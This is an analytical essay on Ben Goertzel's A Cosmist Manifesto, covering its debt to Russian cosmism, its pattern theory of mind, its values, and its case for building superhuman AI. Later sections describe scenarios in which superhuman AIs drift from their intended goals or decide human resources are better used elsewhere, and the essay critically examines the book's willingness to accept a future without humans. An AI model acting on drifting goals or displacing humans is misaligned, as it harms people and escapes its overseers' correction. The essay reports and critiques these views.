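# Ben Goertzel's A Cosmist Manifesto and its case for superhuman AI

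## What is A Cosmist Manifesto, and how much does it owe to Russian cosmism?

*A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), by Ben Goertzel, is a short work of practical philosophy for a period in which humans may build minds greater than their own. Goertzel calls the philosophy Cosmism and says it focuses on "exploring, understanding and enjoying the cosmos, in its inner, outer and social aspects". He thinks people can adopt or reject such a philosophy but can't prove it correct, and he wrote the book to persuade them to adopt it. The name already belonged to the Russian cosmists, a loose group of thinkers who hoped to defeat death and settle space. Goertzel found their views congenial, but it is less clear whether he took much from them besides the name.

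### How the book came about

In 2010 Goertzel was chief executive of two technology firms, Novamente and Biomind, and had long worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI). An AGI can transfer knowledge between domains and handle new situations at least as well as a human. He was also a board member and former chair of Humanity+, which promotes transhumanism, the movement to extend human life and abilities through technology. He had previously been director of research at the Singularity Institute for AI, whose view of AI risk he attacked that October.

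In mid-2009 Goertzel set out to write a few pages on what advanced technology would mean for mind and reality. He wrote for several 18-hour days, put the results on a blog and kept revising them for months. Paul Hughes commented on the draft of the opening chapter, *What Is Cosmism?*, complaining that transhumanists offered artistic and spiritual people little beyond sterile virtual paradises. Goertzel replied that the complaint had inspired new chapters on art and on ecosystems. Humanity+ Press published the book in July 2010, and the transhumanist writer Giulio Prisco responded on the 22nd with a blog post, *Book Review* (2010).

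Goertzel deliberately left references out of the book. He had by then written around a hundred journal papers and wanted to state the fundamentals without the scholarly apparatus. He warns that many of the ideas are not original, and that the thinkers he names are not necessarily the ones who influenced him most. Whether the book names a thinker is therefore only weak evidence of whether that thinker influenced him.

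Goertzel says he chose the word "Cosmism" for lack of a better one. He thought "transhumanism" put humanity at the centre and was too broad, covering many world-views rather than naming one. The transhumanist movement also focused on fairly near-term things such as smart drugs and artificial organs. He found Singularitarianism too narrow. It centres on the Singularity, a hypothetical period in which technology, above all AI, advances faster than unaided humans can follow, and he thought most of his points would hold even if the great changes came gradually. He also wanted room for questions that transhumanists seldom put first, such as whether the universe as a whole has a mind. He says he supports both movements.

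### The Ten Cosmist Convictions

Near the front of the book stand ten statements that Prisco first drafted for the mailing list of the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a small futurist group. Goertzel edited and extended them. In brief:

1. Humans will merge with technology. Some will stay human, with far more options, and others will become new forms of intelligence.
2. We will develop sentient AI and mind uploading, the transfer of a mind out of its biological brain, so that those who choose to upload can live indefinitely.
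3. We will spread to the stars, and meet and merge with other species.
4. We will build virtual worlds able to support sentience, and the divide between physical and synthetic reality will disappear.
5. We will engineer spacetime and develop a scientific "future magic" beyond present imagination.
6. These powers will let us keep most of the promises of religion by scientific means, and one day bring back the dead by "copying them to the future".
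7. Intelligent beings will do more than anything else to shape how the cosmos develops, and will direct it on purpose.
8. Technology will drastically reduce scarcity, and new systems of self-regulation will stop runaway mind-creation from exhausting the resources of the cosmos.
9. New ethical systems will emerge, with the spread of joy, growth and freedom among their principles.
10. All this will give humans and their successors experiences far beyond those of "legacy humans", Goertzel's term for humans whom advanced technology has not transformed.

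These ten claims are extravagant as forecasts. Prisco asks readers to take "will" as expressing intention, not inevitability, in the sense that "we want to do this, we are confident that we can do it". This reading suits some of the claims better than others. People can intend to build virtual worlds, but it is harder to intend that new ethical systems "emerge". Confidence that one can do something is also a belief about what is possible, so the list remains partly predictive, though it sets no dates.

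### Russian cosmism and its late name

George Young (2013), in *Navigating Spaceship Earth*, counts about ten major Russian cosmists, some of them religious thinkers and others scientists, and notes that they did not consider themselves a school. The others start from Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian who slept on a trunk and gave away most of his salary. His one large idea, which he called the common task, was that humanity should drop everything else and literally resurrect everyone who has ever died. He thought that all matter contains particles of our ancestors and that science must learn to rebuild whole persons from them. Children would resurrect their parents, who would resurrect theirs, and so on back to Adam and Eve. The plan requires space travel because some of the particles have drifted off the Earth and the returning generations will need somewhere to live.

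It is also a moral demand. Mikhail Epstein (2021), in *Cosmism*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Filosofia, explains that for Fedorov, sons owe their fathers for the gift of life and must give them life in return. Fedorov saw sex, comfort and fashion as distractions from this duty.

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935), a nearly deaf schoolteacher in the provincial town of Kaluga, worked out much of the early theory of space flight. Michael Hagemeister's *Konstantin Tsiolkovskii and the Occult Roots of Soviet Space Travel* (2012) argues that Tsiolkovsky saw rockets only as a means to an end. He first wanted humanity to leave the Earth so that it could survive overpopulation, an asteroid or the death of the sun. A perfected race would then fill the universe, shed its bodies and turn into a kind of radiation. Tsiolkovsky believed that every atom is alive and begins to feel once it enters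 a plant or an animal. He therefore considered death an illusion, since the atoms scatter and eventually regroup into happier beings. To rid the universe of suffering, he wanted humanity to eliminate all animals, most plants and the humans he judged defective.

Scholars disagree about how closely Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky belong together. Young describes Fedorov guiding the teenage Tsiolkovsky's reading in the Moscow library, and Epstein reports that Tsiolkovsky considered himself a disciple. Hagemeister replies that their solutions to the problem of death are incompatible. He seems clearly right about the doctrine, even if Fedorov did guide Tsiolkovsky's reading, because Tsiolkovsky thought death was unreal and so had no need to resurrect the dead, as Fedorov wanted to do.

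Russian cosmism is a recent label for these thinkers. Hagemeister calls it an invented tradition of the late Soviet period and names a 1970 encyclopedia article by Renata Gal'tseva as one of the earliest sources for the term. Ilya Alexandrov, who elsewhere criticises Hagemeister's account, gives nearly the same date in *On the question of the history of the formation of Russian cosmism*. He finds that participants in the annual Tsiolkovsky memorial readings first identified the group in the late 1960s, and that a 1978 article named Fedorov as its founder.

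Goertzel's brief history says the word originated with the Russian cosmists "in the mid-1800's". The blurb, which Prisco reprinted, says that Tsiolkovsky and others introduced it around 1900. Neither date fits the label. Tsiolkovsky, the only Russian in the brief history, was no more than an infant in the mid-1800s, and he published his philosophical booklets between 1914 and 1931. The earlier date would suit Fedorov's ideas somewhat better, since he was putting forward his proposals as early as the 1860s, but the brief history leaves him out. Related words were in circulation, as the American John Fiske published *Outlines of Cosmic Philosophy* in 1874 and Tsiolkovsky called himself a "biocosmist", but the idea of a Russian cosmist movement came much later.

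### Measuring the debt

Goertzel is open about how little use he made of these predecessors. He writes that he is "largely ignoring the particulars" of earlier uses of the term. His account of Tsiolkovsky consists of two sentences from Wikipedia, which he calls "generally conceptually harmonious" with his own view. They mention space colonies, immortality, the "animated atom" and "radiant mankind", but not the weeding, so Goertzel is agreeing with a favorable summary of Tsiolkovsky. In the comments under *What Is Cosmism?* he goes further and professes "great spiritual and conceptual sympathy" with the Russian cosmists. That sympathy doesn't establish that his ideas came from theirs, which can only be judged by comparing particular ideas.

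Resurrection is the idea that most recalls Fedorov, and it seems to have reached the book through Prisco. In the same comments, Prisco quoted the sixth conviction, cited Fedorov and asked Goertzel for a section on resurrection, because the idea of retrieving the dead could help people accept death. The finished book has chapters on immortality and uploading but none on resurrection. Goertzel does share Fedorov's hatred of death, and his dedication describes the death of great minds as an absurd horror that Cosmists hope to abolish. But wanting to abolish death does not commit him to Fedorov's view that the living have a duty to resurrect the dead.

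The Manifesto also resembles Russian cosmism in a broader way. Boris Groys, who edited an anthology of the Russian cosmists, writes in a passage quoted by ArtReview (2018) that "the promise of technology substitutes for the promise of divine grace," and the sixth conviction makes the same substitution.

Goertzel's panpsychism, the view that everything has some form of mind, closely resembles Tsiolkovsky's on the surface. His first principle is that everything that exists has awareness, or at least "proto-awareness". But he cites the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who described matter as "mind hide-bound with habit". Goertzel also takes from Peirce the "tendency to take habits", the idea that patterns, once they exist, persist far more than they would in a random universe. He and Tsiolkovsky also draw different moral conclusions from panpsychism. Tsiolkovsky used the idea that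 atoms can feel to argue for removing imperfect creatures, whereas Goertzel treats the possibility that everything is a little sentient as a reason for compassion.

The shared interest in space settlement is weaker evidence of Russian influence than one might expect. Tsiolkovsky wanted it for survival and perfection, and Fedorov wanted it to collect and house his ancestors. In the Manifesto's third conviction, the appeal is mostly what one might meet in space. Goertzel didn't need the Russians to suggest the idea, because he grew up on science fiction, where space travel is common.

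Goertzel differs most sharply from the Russian cosmists in making participation a personal choice. In *No Man's Space*, Marina Simakova (2016) finds that most Russian cosmist thought involves a special social responsibility, which arises when individuals recognise their tie to past, present and future humankind. Fedorov expected everyone, believers or not, to help resurrect the dead. For Goertzel, Choice is one of three main values, alongside Joy and Growth, and the convictions let each person decide whether to upload, merge or stay human. He sets no "litmus test" for being a Cosmist and predicts that no Cosmist church of any size will ever exist.

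Most of the sources Goertzel describes are not Russian. He traces the book's theme to when he was between six and nine, reading science fiction alongside Asian history and a text on the life of Buddha. He decided that the science fiction and the Asian material were both trying to go beyond ordinary human reality. He compares his method to Nietzsche's, among others, because he wants to present a whole view of life plainly instead of dissecting small questions. He also quotes *Thus Spake Zarathustra* on the idea that whoever says yes to one joy says yes to all woe.

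Goertzel's Russian connections lie outside the cosmist canon. As a boy he read the esoteric writer Pyotr Ouspensky, whom Hagemeister lists among the mystics fond of the word "cosmic". Hagemeister also lists Helena Blavatsky, who founded Theosophy, a movement from which Tsiolkovsky borrowed ideas and formulas. Some of the likeness between Tsiolkovsky and Goertzel may therefore come from a shared esoteric background, though this is a guess.

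The other connection is Valentin Turchin (1931–2010), the Soviet-American computer scientist to whom Goertzel dedicated the book. They had worked together to commercialise one of Turchin's programming techniques, and they talked about immortality and AI. Goertzel wrote that he had "rarely met anyone more Cosmist", though the two never explicitly discussed Cosmism. Turchin is more likely than Tsiolkovsky to have influenced the book directly.

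### De Garis's war

Goertzel's history names one other user of the word, his friend Hugo de Garis, also an AI researcher. De Garis's Cosmists want to build superhuman AI and let it spread through the universe, and they consider the fate of one species on one planet insignificant by comparison. His Terrans want humans to remain the dominant species on Earth and would stop AI from surpassing them. De Garis expects the two camps to fight a third world war. Goertzel calls this use of the word "generally harmonious" with his own. He applies the same phrase to Tsiolkovsky, which suggests he uses it loosely.

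Goertzel resists this forecast of war. He cites the futurist Ray Kurzweil's retort that such a war would be very short, because the side in favour of technology would have drastically better weapons. Goertzel sees some truth in that, but notes that opponents of technology might ally themselves with a high-tech splinter group. He argues that the conflict is never really "Us versus Them" but "We versus Us", since both sides express the same human nature. He expects people to change technology or perspective so that they no longer have to make the hard choice, which he calls obsoleting the dilemma.

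This reply to de Garis is incomplete, because civil wars are also "We versus Us" and people die in them. Goertzel partly concedes the point, since he cannot rule out violence and grants that the way out "might not entirely be pretty". He offers an attitude to take toward the conflict but little argument that it won't happen.

### Reception among transhumanists

Prisco wrote that there was "not one word that I disagree with" in the book. He had drafted the convictions and encouraged Goertzel to write, so he was not a neutral reader. His review is more informative about transhumanist politics. In 2008 he had resigned from the board of what became Humanity+ to protest its moderation, and he welcomed the book as a sign that the organisation was returning to radical visions. He also went further than Goertzel, who denies that Cosmism is a religion, by proposing it as a "meta-religion" compatible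 with many faiths. Five years later, in *Viewpoints on Modern Cosmism* (2015), he called the book the Bible of modern Cosmism and reported on a conference about the subject. He stressed technological resurrection and continuity with Fedorov, which he presented as his own emphasis within a view he shared with Goertzel.

Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, answered the ten convictions one by one in January 2010, while *A Cosmist Manifesto* was still a blog. In *Brief Comparison of Cosmism and Transfigurism*, which he updated in 2026, he agrees most emphatically about resurrection. He is less sure about uploading, because Mormons regard having a body as a step toward godhood. He expects new scarcities to follow the old ones and warns that prophecies of destruction, like hopeful ones, can come true, partly because some believers think the destruction is necessary.

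The book was received less warmly outside the movement. Simakova mentions it in passing as a work that places Russian cosmism within "pseudoscientific futurology". This description overstates the interest Goertzel showed in the Russian cosmists.

The most searching early criticism came from Ed Porter, a reader of the blog who commented at length on the April 2010 draft. Porter liked its optimism but thought it underplayed the danger that a few selfish people with powerful machines, or the machines themselves, could enslave or kill everyone. In a comment under *What Is Cosmism?*, he then asked whether a Cosmist would have any reason to object if machine minds of equal number or quality took the place of billions of dead humans.

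## What does the book value, and would it accept a future without humans?

Whether a Cosmist could object to machines replacing billions of dead humans depends partly on what a mind is. Goertzel models the world, including minds, as a collection of patterns, an approach he calls patternism. On this view, a mind can in principle be separated from its body.

### Minds as patterns

A Cosmist Manifesto describes a pattern as a "representation as something simpler". For example, the letters AB written fifty times in a row make a string of 100 characters, but the 17-character instruction "write AB 50 times" reproduces all of it. If we measure simplicity by counting characters, the instruction is a pattern in the string because it is 83 percent shorter. A random string of 100 letters usually has no such shortcut.

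The Manifesto gives no formula, and counting characters is only one possible measure of simplicity. Goertzel insists that a pattern exists only relative to a mind that judges simplicity, and someone who can't read "50 times" gains nothing from the short instruction. His own example is the psychedelic drug DMT, which leaves many people who take it convinced that they have met intelligent alien beings. Nearly everyone else finds delusion the simplest explanation, but those who have had the experience find it simpler to suppose that the beings are real. He concludes that what a mind finds simple depends on its experiences. That is plausible as psychology, but it means patternism offers little help in deciding which side is right.

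A Cosmist Manifesto defines an individual mind as the set of patterns associated with an intelligent system, meaning one we can sensibly model as pursuing complex goals in complex environments with limited resources. This definition doesn't require a mind to have neurons or a brain. Goertzel argues that an uploaded Bob Jones would be the same mind as Bob Jones, in the sense that Bob at 4:15 is the same mind as Bob at 4:14. He thinks transferring the brain one neuron at a time would ease worries about continuity. He is less enthusiastic about rebuilding Bob from his writings and videos, which would replace Bob's patterns with similar ones instead of continuing them. He also warns that a human mind in a desktop computer might soon become something nonhuman, because human minds depend so heavily on human bodies.

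The comparison with Bob a minute earlier overlooks that technicians could upload him several times, whereas Bob at 4:14 has only one successor. Goertzel welcomes this possibility and imagines one stream of awareness dividing into several. But two uploads leading different lives are two minds, and they can't both be the one original Bob. Goertzel could answer that the self was never fundamental, since he regards it as a construct that exaggerates its own importance. That answer is consistent, but then it's less clear why anyone should care whether an upload is really Bob.

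Besides endorsing panpsychism, Goertzel puts the odds that psi (telepathy, precognition and the like) is real at 90-10. He had put them at 50-50 until he read a book on the subject by the writer Damien Broderick. Mainstream science rejects psi. The book's ethics don't depend on it, but they are harder to separate from panpsychism.

### Joy, Growth and Choice

Goertzel defines joy as the feeling of increasing unity, togetherness or order. He adapts this from the psychologist Paulhan, who described happiness as the feeling of increasing order about a century earlier. A mind seeks certain patterns in its experience, and when one of them appears, the mind and the experience come together. Because joy comes from an increase in unity, it fades once things stop changing, and most lottery winners end up no happier than other people. Joy also differs from a rush of pleasure. Goertzel says that smoking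 crack produces a brief and intense unity, but only by shutting down many important parts of the mind.

For Goertzel, growth is the creation of new patterns out of old ones, so burning a library and filling the shelves with better books would create new patterns but very little growth. Likewise, he writes that without continuity, selves don't grow but "vanish and are replaced". In his view, a mind keeps its continuity if it changes smoothly and its self feels at each stage that it is preserving itself. A mind that replaced a random 1 percent of its patterns every year could pass this test, even though only about 1 percent of the originals would be left after 460 years. Making the same change overnight would fail the test because it wouldn't be smooth.

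Choice means decisions made by individual minds. Goertzel doesn't believe in the ordinary idea of free will, and he borrows a weaker one, "natural autonomy", from the philosopher Henrik Walter. In Goertzel's version, people own an action if they could have acted differently had their circumstances or inner state been slightly different, can roughly understand how the action came about, and identify with it. He considers this compatible with known physics and neurobiology.

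Of the three values, only Choice requires individual minds. Goertzel says outright that a cosmos without individuals could still contain growth and joy. Growth is easy to accept, because new patterns can form out of old ones with nobody present. Joy is more puzzling, because a feeling seems to need someone to feel it. Presumably panpsychism explains this, since if awareness is everywhere, patterns could come together joyfully without belonging to anyone. A reader who rejects panpsychism has little reason to believe in joy without individuals.

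The values can conflict, and the book doesn't say how to weigh them against each other. A harmonious mind may be joyful but stuck in a rut, so a little inner disharmony can help it grow. Taxing people to feed poor children restricts choice, but the children go hungry without the tax. Continuity can conflict with growth, since a mind that takes care to remain itself may develop more slowly than one that doesn't. Goertzel would leave that last choice to each mind, as far as possible.

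### Why he added choice

An earlier essay, *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel, 2004), shows how he arrived at the list. In it he asked what would count as a good outcome if technology fundamentally changed the nature of life and mind. He began with happiness alone, but that standard would allow what he called the "universal orgasm", a single wave of bliss in which life, intelligence and everything else we know might disappear. He ruled out constant bliss by adding growth, which he then defined as an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe.

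A universe run only for joy and growth would probably not keep humans, who are far from maximally happy and, Goertzel wrote, "basically begging to be transcended". Its rulers could also painlessly annihilate unhappy or unproductive minds and replace them with better ones. Goertzel added choice to joy and growth to form the principle of Voluntary Joyous Growth, under which sentient beings may choose even unhappiness or stagnation.

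When two beings want incompatible things, however, Goertzel favors the one whose choice will lead to greater universal happiness and growth. He considered putting choice first and using joy and growth only to settle conflicts. He thought this was worse because everyone might then choose to live in a private video game forever, unhappy and stagnant, and the principle would give him no grounds to object. One reader, Philip Sutton, urged him to value preserving what already exists, but Goertzel saw no intrinsic value in it. He thought old and new could coexist while there was room for both, but if the universe ever became full of patterns that somebody cherished, he would advocate growth.

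If superhuman minds are capable of more joy and growth than humans, as Goertzel expects, this way of settling conflicts will usually favor them. Human choices would count, but they could be outweighed.

The 2010 book protects humans in one way the essay didn't, by requiring Growth to build on old patterns. A Cosmist can therefore object to machines taking the place of dead humans because the humans didn't choose to die and because replacing them is not growth. Both objections concern how the change came about, and neither implies that a world of joyful, growing machines is worse than a human one merely because it has no humans.

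### Obsoleting the dilemma

When values conflict, Goertzel prefers to find a new technology or perspective that removes the need to choose between them. He expects new dilemmas to follow and sees this as a natural part of growth.

Goertzel's first example is abortion. Compassion is a reason not to kill a fetus, since nobody knows at what point it becomes aware enough that killing it is more like killing a person than killing a sheep. But forcing a woman to have a child she doesn't want violates her choice, her happiness and her ability to grow in her own direction. Goertzel offers no way to draw the line, but he points to birth control, which largely prevents the problem but "doesn't quite work well enough yet", and to a future in which doctors could remove an embryo without pain or danger and incubate it in a laboratory.

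The laboratory womb would make it possible to end a pregnancy without ending the embryo's life. It would also raise the questions of who should bring up the child and whether a woman may object to having a child in the world at all. A woman who is pregnant today has to decide without this option.

Goertzel runs into the same difficulty in his own life. He asks whether he ought to send 80 percent of his income to starving children in Africa and admits that he doesn't send even 10 percent. He says this is partly selfishness and partly because giving so much would leave him less able to create technology and books. He is never quite sure that he is right to value these things above people's lives, but he is "quite sure" that it is right to make the dilemma obsolete by abolishing scarcity. He may be right about that, but children who are starving now may not live to benefit.

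The hardest test of Goertzel's values comes when someone asks whether he would stop working on AI if he knew that its development would directly harm a massive number of people. He answers mainly that a path to AGI that requires massive destruction is "probably a suboptimal path", and that "a better path to AGI can be found". This is sensible advice for a researcher who has time to look for one, but it doesn't answer the question, because the questioner had stipulated that the harm would happen and Goertzel assumes it can be avoided.

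If nobody finds a better path in time, the principle of obsoleting the dilemma doesn't settle whether to stop or continue. Goertzel's talk of a better path suggests that one should at least leave the bad one. In a passage on politics, he also writes that society should allow advanced technologies "except in cases of extreme danger", and massive and certain harm would surely qualify. Stopping therefore seems the more natural reading of the book, though the reason is this exception rather than the principle.

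### "Does Cosmism Advocate Human Extinction?"

In one chapter, Goertzel concedes that joy, growth and choice could all exist without humans, but he denies that Cosmism calls for getting rid of humans. He says abolishing them by force would be a "rather strong violation" of Choice. He wants humans to transform themselves into something more joyful, but only if they wish to. Those who prefer to remain legacy humans may do so, provided they don't diminish the joy, growth and choice of others.

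That proviso could be demanding, and the chapter then considers a case where human survival conflicts with broader values. It compares a static, depressing, fascist world run by humans with a joyful, growing, free world that contains no humans. Goertzel says the Cosmist choice is "obviously" the second. In his view, humans matter as sentient beings and complex systems of patterns, but they are not uniquely important, and if their survival "violently contradicted higher, broader values, then the values would win".

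Goertzel makes the choice easy by putting everything bad on the human side. Many people who are fond of humanity might reluctantly agree with him. It would be more revealing to compare a fairly happy human world with a much happier one without humans, but the book is less definite about that choice. The word "violently" suggests that a modest gain in joy wouldn't be enough, but Goertzel doesn't say how large the gain would have to be. Comparing two finished worlds also leaves out how the humans disappeared from the second, which matters a great deal under his own principles.

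Goertzel thinks such a choice is extremely unlikely to arise, mainly because humans will be too weak, compared with the minds they create, to disturb the joy and growth of the universe even if they try. This addresses the risk of human sabotage, but not the risk that more powerful minds might have other uses for the space and energy humans take up. Goertzel had considered that case in 2004, when he imagined superhuman AIs calculating that the mass and energy devoted to humans would yield more joy and growth elsewhere. Human weakness doesn't make that case less likely. Abundance might, but in the Manifesto Goertzel expects some contention over resources to continue.

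So the book would accept a future without humans if they had all chosen to become something else. In it, Goertzel expects the vast majority to make that choice once they can. In 2004 he gave the name Human Preservationism to the view that humanity must continue even if every human wants to leave it behind, and he knew of no serious transhumanist who held it. He rejects forced extinction in ordinary circumstances but not in every conceivable one. His gut feeling is that a guarantee of human welfare forever would be "bloody hard to come by". He thinks it more feasible to nearly guarantee a peaceful, gradual ascent for humans who want to become something greater, but that is less help to those who want to stay as they are.

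### The TESCREAL criticism

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later coined the acronym TESCREAL for a family of ideas they criticise: transhumanism, Extropianism (an early transhumanist movement), Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism (a community devoted to better reasoning), effective altruism (which looks for the most effective ways of doing good) and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the far future). In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argue that the ideals behind much of the drive to build AGI grew out of twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. They argue that racism, ableism and similar attitudes remain widespread in the movement, and that the systems it builds harm marginalised groups and centralise power. In their view, talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity"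 helps the builders evade accountability.

This thesis is about a movement, and it could be true of the movement but not of Goertzel's book. Globaia, an organisation that has summarised the paper, cautions that not everyone associated with the ideologies holds all the views described.

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh reject the TESCREAL grouping. In their essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they compare it to a conspiracy theory in which a cabal of Silicon Valley elites promotes a single toxic bundle of ideas. They admit that the philosophies have flaws and want a left-wing futurism to correct them. They were still disputing the acronym in 2025, on the Bungacast episode *Are we living in fast times*. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative.

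Goertzel himself listed Cosmism, Singularitarianism, Extropianism and transhumanism together in 2010, before critics made them the first four letters of their acronym. He left the differences to "future sociologists with too much time on their hands" and said the important thing was the network of ideas the movements shared. Torres, in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, traces both the boosters of AI and those who expect it to bring doom to the same bundle of movements. If that is right, the common origin can explain why the two camps share a vocabulary, but you can't tell from the label whether a given member wants to build superhuman AI or stop it.

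The Manifesto doesn't propose selective breeding or coercion, so the charge of eugenics fits it poorly if that is what the charge means. It also doesn't take up Tsiolkovsky's wish to weed out defective humans. Goertzel complains that Western culture puts far too much emphasis on innate talent and too little on practice, which is nearly the opposite of what eugenicists believed.

The charge is stronger if it concerns Goertzel's habit of ranking minds and wanting to improve the inferior ones. He writes that if humans keep fighting after scarcity has ended, the only solution will be to modify the human brain, but he doesn't explain what should happen to people who refuse. He also calls the world-views of "pre-civilized tribes" silly and limited, though elsewhere he credits the same cultures with understanding that awareness is everywhere. The accusation of hiding behind talk of safety seems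 misplaced, because he openly declines to guarantee human welfare.

Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols, instead of trying to build AGI. Goertzel had considered something similar, and he granted that narrow AI systems could probably do "a fairly good job" of serving human needs. But he wanted to go further because he thinks creating greater minds is valuable in itself.

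## Why does the book want superhuman AI built, and what does it say about the risks?

Goertzel gives three reasons for building superhuman AI, one of which is that greater minds are valuable in themselves. A more practical reason is that it could help us end death, disease and material scarcity. Humans forget things, communicate slowly and control their own attention badly, and he expects superhuman minds to instantly solve problems that occupy clever scientists for years. But he also says that narrow AI, which can do only particular tasks, could meet these needs fairly well, so superhuman AI would mainly add speed. That speed matters a great deal to people who are dying now, though it is a weaker reason to build superhuman AI if narrow AI could find the same cures a few years later with much less danger.

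Goertzel also argues for building superhuman minds for their own sake. He writes that there is intrinsic value in helping them "to come into existence", just as there is in helping other humans, since they will experience joy and growth beyond our reach. But a person who goes without help is worse off, while a mind that is never built doesn't exist to be worse off. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that the universe is better for containing more joy and growth, no matter whose. He probably accepts this, but it also implies that happy couples have a moral reason to go on having happy children, and most people don't think couples wrong anyone by stopping.

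A Cosmist could answer that we have a reason to create joyful minds but no duty to. That is easier to believe, and a modest reason would be enough if creating them were safe. Since it isn't, the reason has to outweigh the danger to people who already exist. The minds' possible misery also has to count against creating them if their possible joy counts in favor. Goertzel believes that any intelligence with finite computing resources will feel woe as well as joy, and he mentions that building superhuman minds poses risks to those minds too. Even a strong reason to create them wouldn't be much of a reason to hurry, because a botched attempt could lose all of their joy, while waiting a century would lose only a century of it.

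Goertzel's remaining reason is that he expects most humans to choose to become such minds themselves. He offers no evidence for this forecast. He makes a similar one about a "global brain", a collective intelligence of linked humans and machines, which he thinks nearly everyone would join because people generally adopt cheap and convenient technology. But becoming another kind of mind is a much bigger step than buying a phone, and Goertzel acknowledges elsewhere that some people badly want not to live forever. If people did not join the global brain, it would still influence everything they did through their cars and household appliances, so leaving them alone would not be enough to respect their choice.

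It is also unclear how much of a person would survive merging with a machine. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, reports de Garis's view that a grain of sand could in principle compute far more than the whole human race does now, and that the human part of a hybrid mind would therefore soon be irrelevant. In any case, wanting to become a greater mind is a reason to build a separate one only if we need its help to invent uploading.

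### The technical bet

In 2010 Goertzel thought superhuman AGI might arrive within a few decades, conceivably within one, and would almost certainly arrive this century. He listed several possible routes, including copying the brain at some level of abstraction, learning from patterns in text with the help of resources such as Google, letting a robot with little built-in structure learn from experience, and evolving artificial life until it became intelligent.

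Goertzel himself hoped to build such an AI by combining learning algorithms associated with different kinds of memory. The software would control physical robots and characters in virtual worlds, and people would teach it much as they teach a child, leading it through the same stages of development. But it would keep developing after it reached the level of an adult. Goertzel thought the hard part was getting the algorithms to help rather than hamper each other, which he calls cognitive synergy. Engineers would have to design this synergy, which evolution produced in the brain.

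The large language models that lead the field in 2026 came mainly from the text-learning approach, which Goertzel listed but didn't choose. His current project, Hyperon, is closer to the one he chose, since it combines neural networks, logical reasoning and evolutionary learning around a shared store of knowledge.

### "Bring it on", with a condition

In the chapter on superhuman AI, Goertzel discusses the dangers in half a page, under the heading "What About the Risks?". He admits they exist, says Cosmists should manage them intelligently instead of shrinking from them, and ends with "Design it with proper values in mind, then bring it on".

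Goertzel is much more careful in a later chapter, "Building 'Gods'", where he imagines creating a benevolent entity of superhuman intelligence and power. He says we will need much more study to know whether and when this is the best thing to do. He thinks we don't thoroughly understand the risks and benefits and probably never will. Cosmism, he writes, "doesn't advocate jumping rashly into such an enterprise", though it does favor putting significant resources into exploring it. He also explains his doubts about guaranteeing human welfare by saying that growth always involves risk.

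These passages are compatible if we take the words about proper values seriously, so that "Bring it on" applies only after somebody has worked out what those values are and how to get a machine to keep them. But Goertzel says very little about how to do this in his chapters on AI and risk. The nearest thing to a method there is teaching the system like a child, which he presents as a way to make it intelligent rather than good. More study may not help as much as he hopes, because he also thinks we can no more know what a godlike AI we built would do than a cockroach can predict an election.

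His chapter on goals makes the task look even harder, because a machine that starts out with proper values could end up with others. Goertzel suggests that as a mind becomes more intelligent, it may discover top-level goals that its earlier versions couldn't have understood, and that it can adopt them spontaneously rather than by plan. This doesn't trouble him. He writes, "Goals grow, goals drift", and regards the process as part of how the universe evolves.

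Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, supply much of what the book leaves out. They would give an AGI explicit top goals, let it derive smaller goals from them, and keep the top goals relatively stable. They don't want to copy human motivation closely, because people with great power and no oversight often abuse that power. Humans would teach the AGI ethics in stages, with sharing before abstract justice. They would play alongside it in a virtual world, reward or correct it, and explain why. The teachers would have to follow their own principles, since the AGI would be watching them. Humans would also take part in the early stages of its self-improvement, which should go slowly.

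This was still a plan. The goals Goertzel and Pitt were giving their game characters included keeping up their energy and seeking company, and they hadn't chosen these goals to make the characters friendly to humans. They also say their methods can only improve the odds, by an amount that seems impossible to estimate.

### The argument from competition

If nobody knows how to instil the right values, it seems sensible to wait. Goertzel's answer is that other people won't. His argument goes roughly as follows:

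1. No central authority decides which technologies to develop, or how fast. If a benevolent one existed, we should almost surely handle dangerous technologies very differently.
2. Many groups are developing powerful technologies without coordinating, and many of them have the military aim of helping some humans dominate others.
3. If those groups succeed first, the results could be destructive and might even wipe out the species.
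4. Well-meaning developers who hold back make it more likely that those groups will succeed first.
5. The most ethical course may therefore be to move rapidly toward beneficial uses.

Goertzel calls the argument strong but "not unassailable". He doesn't spell out the fourth step, though the conclusion requires it. He treats the argument as an example of the proactionary principle, which holds that we should weigh the downsides of inaction against those of action.

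Goertzel and Pitt give the best support for the idea that somebody will build AGI whatever the rest of us do. Once a breakthrough makes human-level AGI look close, they argue, countries that ban it will fall behind those that don't, and a secret AGI project will be much harder to detect than a nuclear test. Before such a breakthrough, governments wouldn't know what to ban, because nobody can draw a clear line between narrow AI and early AGI. A dozen experts had held a workshop largely to devise tests for this distinction and reached no definite conclusion. A poorly enforced ban might even give the lead to "rogue nations" that care less about ethics. This is a good case against relying on a ban, but there are many options between a ban and a race. Developers could agree to slow down, for example, or accept inspections.

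A bigger problem is that every developer can use the same argument. Each thinks its own intentions are better than its rivals', so each has a reason to speed up, and the rivals then speed up in response. Goertzel's own example of what motivated people can achieve is the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worked fast because they feared their enemies. He adds that the scientists on Hitler's rival project were less motivated. On his account, then, the fear of losing a race produced the bomb quickly even though the competitor was not racing nearly as hard.

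Billions of people who have no part in building superhuman AI would face its risks without having agreed to them, which is hard to reconcile with the value Goertzel places on Choice. He could reply that military developers also endanger people without their consent. That's fair, but the case for moving fast then depends on whether it lowers the total danger, which he doesn't try to estimate.

Goertzel and Pitt want to start early for a different reason. The same ideas will produce results faster on better computers, so they would rather do the work while computers are slow enough for ethical theory to keep up. This argument was ingenious in 2012, but it gives no reason to hurry once fast computers have arrived. Early success could also speed everything up by attracting money. They expect this, but hope some of the money will go to ethics.

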